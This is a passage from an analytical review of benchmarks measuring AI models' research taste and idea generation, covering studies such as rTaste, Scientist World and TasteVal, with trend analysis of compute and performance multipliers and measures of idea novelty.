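Fewer crashes could explain the whole increase in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246, even if the ideas got no better. The unmodified pre-training code would earn a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307. If every idea that ran had merely matched it, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. Si and colleagues found that ideas proposed after longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

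Failed ideas affect search and reinforcement learning differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe idea always scores 0.31, while a bold idea scores 0.33 if it runs but crashes 60% of the time and then scores 0. Bold ideas average 0.13, so training for average reward discourages them. But a search that tries ten bold ideas and keeps the best has a 99% chance of finding one that scores 0.33.

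Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this result. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to suggest changes that improve an executor's score (the last row of their results). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as executor, its suggestions did as well as Sonnet's own on average, and the best of three runs scored higher, at 63.1 compared with 60.9. They trained it on 1,000 situations from ten competitions, while Si and colleagues used one unchanging prompt per task, which probably makes it easier for a model to settle on one answer. The two studies also used different tasks and models.

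### Whether more varied ideas help

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied variety directly, using about 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench by agents built on six models. These agents begin by drafting up to five ideas. For each idea, Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded what type of machine-learning model the agent planned to train, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images. They measured variety by entropy:

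$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of ideas that use type $k$. The entropy of five ideas is zero if they all use the same type and 2.32 if each uses a different one.

Agents with more varied ideas won medals more often (correlation 0.57), but this doesn't show that variety caused their success. The agents formed two groups. Those using o3 and OpenAI's two open models had varied ideas and won many medals, while those using Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM had less varied ideas and won few. Stronger models may produce more varied ideas and also write better code.

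In the controlled experiment, all agents were built on DeepSeek R1 and attempted 22 competitions ten times each in two scaffolds. The normal prompt included the agent's earlier drafts, along with instructions to vary its ideas and to start with something simple before trying more complex approaches. The altered prompt kept the earlier drafts but replaced those instructions with a request for similar ideas. Agents with the altered prompt won fewer medals and did worse on other measures of performance.

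This is better evidence that variety helps, but the altered prompt also removed the advice to begin simply, which may itself be useful. The experiment also reduced variety below its normal level, so it can't show that raising variety above that level would help.

Variety may help partly by protecting against poor execution. If each of five unrelated approaches has a 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. If all five are versions of the same approach and fail for the same reason, the chance stays close to 30%. If so, variety should matter less as executors become more reliable, though a bad approach can still fail when it is executed perfectly.

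The scaffold also affects which ideas a model has. In the AIDE scaffold, 70% of o3's first drafts used one of two types of model. In another scaffold, AIRA-Greedy, the four most common types made up 68%. A study that compares ideators in different scaffolds may therefore be measuring differences between the scaffolds' prompts.

### Experiments that models chose for themselves

In the studies so far, someone other than the model had chosen the problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven papers on language processing and let them decide what to investigate. The papers came out in August and September 2026, so the models had little follow-up work to copy.

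Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment it had to name one measurement and a threshold, such as an accuracy gain of more than five points, and estimate the probability that the result would pass. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Every model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies, in which two proposed ideas, one criticised them and one chose the final five. One agent's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

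Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the experiments. They received one experiment at a time and weren't told who had proposed it. Each had up to 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. A second machine then reran the evaluation code.

The executors produced results for 412 of the 415 experiments (99%). The rate for GPT-5 in Si and colleagues' study was much lower, at 42% to 78%, partly because newer models are better and partly because Kanke's executors could test and debug their code, while the earlier system ran each code change once. Because almost every experiment ran, differences between proposals are much less likely to come from crashes.

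The two executors and Grok 4.7 judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was. Two of these three judges also searched for earlier work that had answered the same question. By these standards, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. The four larger models produced about three such experiments in every set of five, and the two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, produced about one.

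| Ideator | Sound, valuable and new, out of five (alone / team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious, in total | Sound experiments that passed their threshold (alone / team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 / 3.29 | 42 | 24% / 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 / 3.71 | 42 | 27% / 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 / 2.86 | 7 | 57% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 / 3.14 | 10 | 53% / 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 / 2.00 | 13 | 33% / 25% |
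| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 / 1.00 | 12 | 39% / 38% |

Because the same executors carried out every model's ideas, the smaller models' lower scores reflect their proposals more than their coding. Their experiments often ran correctly but didn't answer the question. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but they gave informative evidence only 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Sol's. All six models were current in October 2026, so the results show a difference between model sizes and don't measure how much ideas have improved since earlier generations.

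GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. An experiment counted if at least two of three reviewer models rated it as something few or none of ten researchers would think of, and as building on the paper or opening a new direction. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the reviewers, so it may have favored ideas from its own model family. But both models also led when Kanke looked at each reviewer's ratings separately, including those from Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

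The less obvious experiments were not clearly better. The reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the experiments that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed.

The pass rates are not a fair measure of quality either, because each ideator set its own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, which is a stricter test. On one paper, four sets of proposals included an experiment on the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the experiments passed with a threshold of five points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was eight.

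#### Whether the models could pick their best experiment

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a baseline forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. Kanke measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192 and the baseline scored 0.240.

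But the agents' research didn't clearly help them forecast the results. Kanke asked a fresh copy of each model to forecast the same results after seeing only the paper and the five proposals. The agents' scores were better than the fresh copies' by 0.006, with a margin of error from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, slightly better than the agents' scores.

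The rankings were even less useful. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, while a random pick would match it in 20%. But the experiment the agent had written first was the favourite about as often. The top-ranked experiment did better by three percentage points, with a margin of error from eight points worse to 15 points better. The two were the same experiment in 47% of sets.

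Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had produced from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass, but a researcher with money for only one experiment might learn more from a riskier one.

The agents may have had little reason to rank carefully, because they knew all five experiments would run. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, which would test their judgement more directly. Having people do the same would add the human comparison the study lacks.

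Models assigned all the quality labels, and some of these judges often disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed barely more often than chance on whether an experiment had followed its plan (0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.27 on novelty and 0.56 to 0.69 on value. Together, the judges caught eight of ten flaws that Kanke had planted as a check. The gap between larger and smaller models is wide enough to remain despite considerable error in the labels, but the order of the four larger models changed from paper to paper.

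Kanke also found that the executor mattered. The judges rejected as unsound 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented, compared with 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol implemented. The two executors alternated across papers, so this difference should not have favoured any one ideator by much.

### Improving a method and designing a new one

In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) compared two tasks that require different amounts of invention. They built Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 machine-learning papers that AI agents turned into runnable research problems. Each problem includes a scaled-down version of the paper's experiments and a working copy of its method.

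In "improve" mode, a model receives the published method and tries to beat it. In "innovate" mode, it receives the problem without the method and has to design its own. The score for a paper is

$$\text{FNI} = 100 \sum_c \frac{w_c\,\delta_c}{\sigma_c\, b}$$

where $\delta_c$ is the gain over the published method on measure $c$, $w_c$ is the weight of that measure, and $\sigma_c$ is how widely a fixed group of leading models varied on it. Dividing by $\sigma_c$ makes it possible to combine accuracy, speed and other measures. The constant $b$ sets the typical size of that group's scores, ignoring sign, to 100. A score of zero matches the published method.

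Lu and colleagues tested the models on ten of the problems, chosen because they need little computing. Claude Fable 5 was best at improving existing methods. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was best at designing new ones, with Fable 5 second and GLM 5.2, an open model, third. Across all the models, rank in one mode only loosely predicted rank in the other. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two modes measure related but distinct abilities.

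That is plausible, but with only ten problems and results that vary a lot between attempts, two rankings would agree only loosely even if they measured the same ability. The modes also don't separate ideas from execution, since improving a method takes ideas and designing one takes a lot of coding. Differences in effort don't seem to explain the scores, which had almost no relationship with computing time or the number of steps an agent took.

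The models beat the published method in 84% of attempts in improve mode and 74% in innovate mode. Lu and colleagues describe the innovate-mode result as surpassing human researchers, but this is an overstatement because the original researchers designed their methods for full-sized experiments and often had other aims, while the models optimised for the scaled-down version. Some of the models may also have been trained on the papers.

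Another experiment in Scientist World comes closer to testing ideas alone. Lu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B at three stages of training and had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out its ideas for ten papers that weren't part of the training. The original model's ideas had a median score of 41. The median rose to 84 after training on examples of other models' research, then to 106 after reinforcement learning based on the measured results of earlier ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to follow each idea exactly, so the improvement probably comes from the ideas.

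Even the untrained model's ideas beat the published methods on the typical paper, although Qwen3-8B is far too small to do such research alone. A strong executor can evidently get good results from modest ideas, perhaps because it fills in details that the proposal leaves out. Better ideas still helped, since the median score more than doubled with the same executor. All of these scores come from one strong executor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Having an older model carry out the same three sets of ideas would show how much of the improvement depends on the executor.

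## Choosing experiments and reading results, with coding ability held fixed

In TasteVal, the model under test makes the choices that follow a research proposal, and the same coding agent does the programming for every model. In Scientist World, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out other models' ideas and so made many of those choices for them. Jaffe and Sherburn, who released TasteVal as a preprint in October 2026, tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026 on eight machine-learning tasks and compared them with 24 human experts.

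### How a run works

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher and the programming agent the Coder. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8, run at high reasoning effort in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder carries out exactly what the description specifies. If an important detail is missing, the Coder reports a failure instead of guessing. Its reports contain measurements, loss curves and notes on bugs, but no explanations of the results or suggestions for what to try next.

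Two monitors, also built on Opus 4.8, enforce this division. One reads each description before the Coder does and rejects any that dictate code or leave research decisions open. The other checks the Coder's reports for advice and for scores that the Researcher isn't allowed to see. Without these rules, a Researcher could write "filter the German pages sensibly" and get credit for the Coder's judgement.

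A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first. Only 1.3% of the models' runs and none of the experts' reached the real-time limit. GPU hours count only while the chip is working, so a Researcher can think and read papers without using them up. It can run only one experiment at a time, but it can watch the training curves, ask another model about the Coder's progress, and cancel an experiment that looks unpromising.

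The Researcher sees how each submission scores on a validation set. At the end it marks one submission as official, and that submission's score on a hidden test set becomes the result of the run.

The experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets, and the Coder wasn't told whether a person or a model had written an experiment. At least two experts attempted each task, and the expert baseline is the best of about three attempts. This is a demanding standard because a model's result combines six runs per task rather than keeping only the best.

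### Computing time saved and results achieved

Suppose the best expert on a task needs all 40 hours to reach their final score, and a model reaches the same score in 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. In general,

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{T_{\text{expert}}(s)}{T_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $T(s)$ is the GPU time needed to reach score $s$, and $s$ is the best score that both of them reached. If the model finishes below the expert, $s$ is the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed only about 7% of o1's computing time to match its final result. On a 40-hour run, that is less than three hours.

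Most benchmarks record only the result. A measure of computing time has the advantage that forecasters can put it straight into their models.

The performance multiplier ignores how long the model took:

$$\text{performance multiplier} = \frac{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{naive}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here each $s$ is a final test score, and the naive baseline is a weak starting solution. If the model in the example keeps improving and finishes the 40 hours at 1.5 times the expert's normalised score, its performance multiplier is 1.5. In the data-selection task, for instance, the naive baseline might have a loss of 4.0, the expert 3.6 and the model 3.4 (these numbers are invented), so the model lowers the loss by 0.6 and the expert by 0.4.

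The two measures can differ widely for the same model. If the model had matched the expert after 20 hours and then found nothing better, its compute multiplier would still be 2, but its performance multiplier would be only 1.

### Putting GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 on one scale

Comparing models with experts works poorly for very weak models. Suppose an expert's first submission takes one hour and beats everything that two old models produce in 40 hours. Both models then get a multiplier of about 1/40, even if one is much worse than the other. The comparison also works poorly for very strong models, because it measures how quickly a model reached the expert's best score but not how far the model exceeded it.

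Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the human experts, and Claude Opus 5.0 at maximum effort. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. They then link the references through models that can be measured against two of them.

An invented example shows how the link works. Suppose a model has a multiplier of 0.8 against the experts and 0.4 against the Opus 5.0 reference. The Opus 5.0 reference must then be 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as efficient as the experts. If a newer model has a multiplier of 1.2 against the Opus 5.0 reference, its multiplier against the experts is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. (The reference combines the best of several Opus 5.0 runs, so it is stronger than a typical run by that model.)

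The real calculation does this separately for each task and averages over several linking models, using only those with overall multipliers between 0.05 and 3 against both references. With this method, new references can extend the scale without changing old scores. Its main assumption is that one reference is more efficient than another by the same factor at every score, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But the recent trend hardly depends on this assumption. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured every model directly against the experts, or changed which models could serve as links, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

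### How the scores changed

The table lists 12 of the models in order of release, with 95% intervals in brackets. The expert baseline is 1 on both measures.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 (0.02–0.23) | 0.29 (0.09–0.59) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
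| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 (0.49–1.14) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

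Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the 17 models that were at the frontier when released, leaving out three open models. A single exponential trend fits the compute multiplier badly, because growth was slow at first and fast later. Two separate trends fit much better, with the break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Before then the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54), and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). If there were only one trend, a break this clear would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand.

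The raw figures match the fitted rate. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, or three doublings, in a little over nine months. The date of the break is less certain. When the researchers recalculated the trend 1,000 times with randomly redrawn tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and usually at a nearby release in the rest. To check whether the two newest models alone had produced the acceleration, they also repeated the analysis without them. The typical doubling time was still 3.0 months, but the break was clear in only 82% of the recalculations.

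A general speed-up in AI progress doesn't explain the break either, because experimental taste also began improving faster relative to general capability at GPT-5.2. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 units of the Epoch Capabilities Index before that model and every 4.6 units afterwards (3.1 to 8.8). Cheating doesn't account for the highest scores, since an audit found none in any run by Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, or Opus 5.0 at maximum effort.

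The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break in the trend (p = 0.12).

### How both trends can be true

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released 30 months apart, the compute multiplier (the saving in computing time) rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier (the improvement in the final result) rose about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold.

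This makes sense if progress on a task gets slower as a run goes on. Suppose an expert improves like this (the numbers are invented):

| GPU hours used by the expert | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's normalised score | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A model that needs its full 40 hours to reach a score of 0.75 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. Its successor reaches 0.90, for a multiplier of 0.5, and the next model reaches 1.00, for a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles each time, while the final score rises by 20% and then 11%, because a slightly better result corresponds to many more hours of computing where an expert's progress is slow.

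Part of the December break may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models. If final scores improve at a steady rate, the compute multiplier will grow faster once models reach the range where experts also find progress hard. Results for shorter runs support this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped early, the compute multiplier's recent doubling time lengthened, while the performance multiplier's fell to 10.5 months for five-hour runs. The two rates should move closer together like this if scores are still climbing quickly in the first hours.

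At the fitted rates, three months of progress halves the computing time needed to reach a given score and raises the score that a model reaches in 40 hours by about 15%. The three-month figure therefore reflects a real saving in computing time for a laboratory that wants a particular result, but it is easy to misread as a doubling in how good the results are.

The performance multiplier shows no significant break, but with 17 models and such wide margins, a modest acceleration could easily go undetected. The best candidate for a break in that series is also December 2025.

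### What newer models do better, and what experts still do better

Older models such as o1 often got one submission to work and then spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Newer models more often find improvements late in a run. After the first 30 GPU hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved the score of the chosen submission, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The newer models also describe their experiments more completely. The monitor rejected about 16 descriptions per run from GPT-4 and about one every two runs from Opus 5.5.

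Better use of known methods seems to account for the gains, since Jaffe and Sherburn found no submission that contained a wholly new component.

Experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. In the runs the researchers read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run. They then ignored any change that improved the score by less than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

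A small calculation supports the experts' caution. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, a new method that is no better will appear to improve the score by at least 0.01 about 24% of the time. A researcher who accepts every such gain will soon be building on changes that do nothing. TasteVal's scoring has little noise by design, although training still varies, so caution probably matters less here than on a problem with noisier measurements. Models might lose some of their lead on such problems.

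Experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, while Fable 5.1 usually put several training runs into one experiment. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one, mainly when there was a bug. Every expert asked about the Coder's progress, typically 28 times in a run, whereas almost a third of the models' runs included no questions.

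Choosing the official submission also tests how well a Researcher reads its results, because the submission with the best validation score isn't always the best on the test set. The strongest and weakest models lost the least by choosing the wrong submission, and models in between lost more. The weakest models' small losses may not reflect good judgement, since their submissions may differ so little that the choice hardly matters.

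Although the experts had better habits, Opus 5.5 matched them with less than half as much computing time. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the Coder and the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including pay of $119 an hour. The experts might have done better with more GPU time, as people did in RE-Bench when METR gave them more hours, but Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that it would put them ahead.

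### Letting one agent do everything

A Researcher that can't see the code may miss something useful, such as an odd pattern in the data or an avoidable slow step. To test whether the split held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and program them, with the same budgets and six runs on each of the eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split. The ratio of the split multiplier to the combined one was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could have made a moderate difference in either direction, but probably not a large one.

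The single agent performed about as well but worked differently. It carried out about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Its model fees were also about half as high, at $101 per run instead of $190.

The check covers only one model, which is good at programming. An older model that had to write its own code would probably do much worse than you would expect from its TasteVal score. A benchmark that combined coding with choosing experiments and reading results could therefore show a steeper rise across generations, which is the reason for separating them.

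The split also leaves a possible bias towards Claude models, because the Coder and the monitors are all Opus 4.8. As with GPT-5 in Si and colleagues' study, a shared executor may carry out some models' descriptions better than others'. TasteVal's results show no clear sign of this bias, since the monitor rejected GPT-6 Astra's descriptions about as rarely as Opus 5.5's. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't repeat the test with a Coder from another company, which would show whether the bias exists.

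### Hiding the measure of success

In the standard tasks, the Researcher can check at any time how good a submission is. Most researchers can't do this and must devise their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher had no validation data or scoring program. It knew that there would be a final score, but not how that score would be calculated.

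| Model | Compute multiplier, standard version | Compute multiplier, measure hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% |

Both models lost roughly half their efficiency or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The drops are similar, so they give no reason to think that taste improves more slowly when the goal is less clear, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

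Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Working out what a good measure would look like is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 was better at it here.

The figure of 0.54 is a lower bound on Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts working under the same conditions. The experts had the scoring program, and they would probably have slowed down without it too. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5.0 is half as efficient as an expert on unclear problems.

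### More thinking between experiments

Because thinking uses no GPU time, a model might raise its compute multiplier by reasoning for longer before each experiment. Opus 5.0's higher multipliers at higher effort settings suggest this. Jaffe and Sherburn had the model reason even more with a scaffold called ReAct-Super-Think. While an experiment runs, the model must keep working until it has written 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished.

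On the six tasks in this comparison, Opus 5.0 with the scaffold was 1.38 times as efficient as it was at maximum effort, and it cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have improved efficiency. At the recent rate of progress, a 1.38-fold gain is equivalent to about 1.4 months of model progress.

The model's behavior changed in ways that resemble careful scientific practice. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. If the gain is real, some of the difference between model generations may come from how much the models think rather than which ideas they are able to think of. Jaffe and Sherburn ran most models at high or maximum settings, but a setting with the same name can allow very different amounts of reasoning in different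 models.

### Predicting results without running the experiment

A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it, so good predictions should save computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn collected 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and some by models, from 120 runs on four of the tasks. They gave each model they tested a description of an experiment, plus the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked it to predict the new experiment's validation score.

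They measured the error relative to how much scores had been changing:

$$\text{error} = \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores in the run}}\right)$$

If scores in a run have been changing by 0.02 from one experiment to the next and a prediction misses by 0.01, the error is 0.5. The cap of 2 keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average.

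Always predicting that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of about 0.211, because repeating the same training produces slightly different scores. The best models' average error is about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and a smooth curve fits the decline fairly well. If this trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This steady progress makes the sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier harder to attribute to better foresight. Either the newer models improved in other ways, such as choosing more useful experiments, or small gains in foresight now save a lot of computing time.

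These figures compare the models with simple rules rather than experts, so they don't show whether people would have predicted the results better. The low foresight score is consistent with Kanke's finding that agents' forecasts beat a baseline. Kanke asked only whether a result would pass a threshold, which a forecaster can often get right without knowing the exact number.

### How much weight eight tasks can bear

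The same model's multipliers on two tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more, which is the main reason the intervals are wide. In the standard scaffold, only Opus 5.5's interval lies entirely above 1. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 may be better or worse than the expert baseline.

The trend is more reliable than any single value because the same errors affect every model. If the eight tasks happen to suit AI models, every model's multiplier is too high, and the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. But if some tasks suit only the newest models, a different set of tasks could give a different rate, and resampling the same eight can't show how different.

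The intervals also don't account for which experts took part, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the experts' results fixed. With about three experts per task and large differences between people, another group could have produced a noticeably stronger or weaker baseline. Opus 5.5's interval begins at 1.15, so a somewhat stronger group might have erased its clear lead, though the growth rate would have changed much less.

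The early part of the trend is also weaker evidence because GPT-4 and GPT-4o couldn't reliably use tools over a long run, so they worked in a simpler scaffold and only wrote descriptions of experiments. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well in both scaffolds, which is reassuring but doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done in the other one. The estimate since December 2025 doesn't have this problem, because all those models used the same scaffold, apart from differences in how their providers shorten a long history.

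Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight tasks themselves and have not released them, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair, including whether each one rewards good experiments or mainly knowledge of one recent technique. Each task went through reviews of its specification, trial runs by agents, and an attempt by a person to break it. These precautions are sensible, but readers can't verify the outcome. The published data-selection task gives only an idea of the style.

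### From one GPU to a research programme

The tasks are also easier to work on than most frontier research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher runs its experiments one after another on one GPU. Large laboratories train models on thousands of chips and run many experiments at once. TasteVal doesn't test whether a researcher can judge if a result from a small model will hold for a large one, which researchers at these laboratories must do and where a wrong answer can be very expensive.

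Jaffe and Sherburn rated their TasteVal tasks on the 16-point messiness scale that Kwa and colleagues had used. The tasks averaged 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's older tasks. TasteVal is therefore less tidy than many benchmarks, but it lacks some of the features that matter most in real work, such as coordinating with other people and finding a measure of success. Owen's answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* is no, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. This is compatible with the TasteVal result, since a model can need less computing time than an expert on a well-defined problem and still be unable to take over a research programme.

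The largest omission is choosing the problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn did for every Researcher. Models seem weaker at judging what is worth pursuing. In the test by Baig and colleagues, even the best model picked the stronger safety proposal less reliably than other researchers probably would. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar weakness in political economy when they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

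## Whether newer models' ideas are more original

TasteVal rewards any experiment that works, whether or not its method is new, so a model could beat the experts just by applying known techniques well. Whether newer models are also more original depends on what "novel" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different properties.

### Four things called novelty

An idea can be novel because nobody has published it, or because it differs greatly from the papers its author started from. Researchers who study hundreds of ideas at once often use "novelty" to mean how much the ideas differ from one another. In finished work, novelty can mean that a method contains a working component with no precedent.

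An invented example based on the data-selection task shows how these can differ. Suppose a model reads one paper on grading web pages for quality and another on training a language model on easy text before hard text. It then proposes grading every page and training on the pages in order of grade.

| Test | Result for this idea |
|---|---|
| Absence from the literature | Passes, if nobody has published this combination |
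| Distance from the source papers | Fails, because both halves come from papers the model has just read |
| Variety across many ideas | Depends on the model's other ideas, and fails if most of them also join two known methods |
| A new component that works | Fails, even if the idea lowers the loss a great deal |

In 2024, experts rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas as more novel than human ones, probably by judging whether they had seen anything similar before. LigBench's novelty score rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and then barely changed. It mostly reflects how different an idea is from the closest published papers. Both methods rate each idea separately, so they can't detect whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of thing.

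### How widely the proposals range

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) tested for this kind of repetition using 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. A language model extracted each paper's central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then received only the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed an idea consisting of a motivation and a method.

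GPT-5.4-mini sorted each motivation into one of seven types, such as a missing explanation, a shortage of resources or a "bridge" between separate lines of work, and sorted the methods into seven types of their own. Its labels closely matched those two of the researchers gave to a sample of 150 papers (0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Only 12.1% of the human papers were motivated by a bridge, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the papers and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. The table shows how evenly each source spread its ideas over the seven types, measured as entropy divided by its maximum. A value of 1 means that all seven types are equally common, and 0 means that every idea is of the same type.

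| Source | Release year | Spread of motivations | Spread of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | – | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.658 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 0.640 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.598 | 0.723 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 0.550 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 0.683 | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 0.642 | 0.828 |
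| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.758 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0.737 | 0.879 |

All nine models' ideas cover a narrower range than the human papers. But every model from 2026 used a wider range of methods than every model from 2025. The average score for methods rose from 0.73 to 0.85, closing about 60% of the gap to the human papers. The average for motivations rose only from 0.61 to 0.68, and the scores from the two years overlap. The newer models therefore seem to propose more varied ways of solving problems, while their reasons for working on those problems are only slightly more varied.

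This comparison between years is rough because all four older models are open and three of the newer ones are not. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference between years, since the larger Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models had almost the same spread of methods as the smaller ones.

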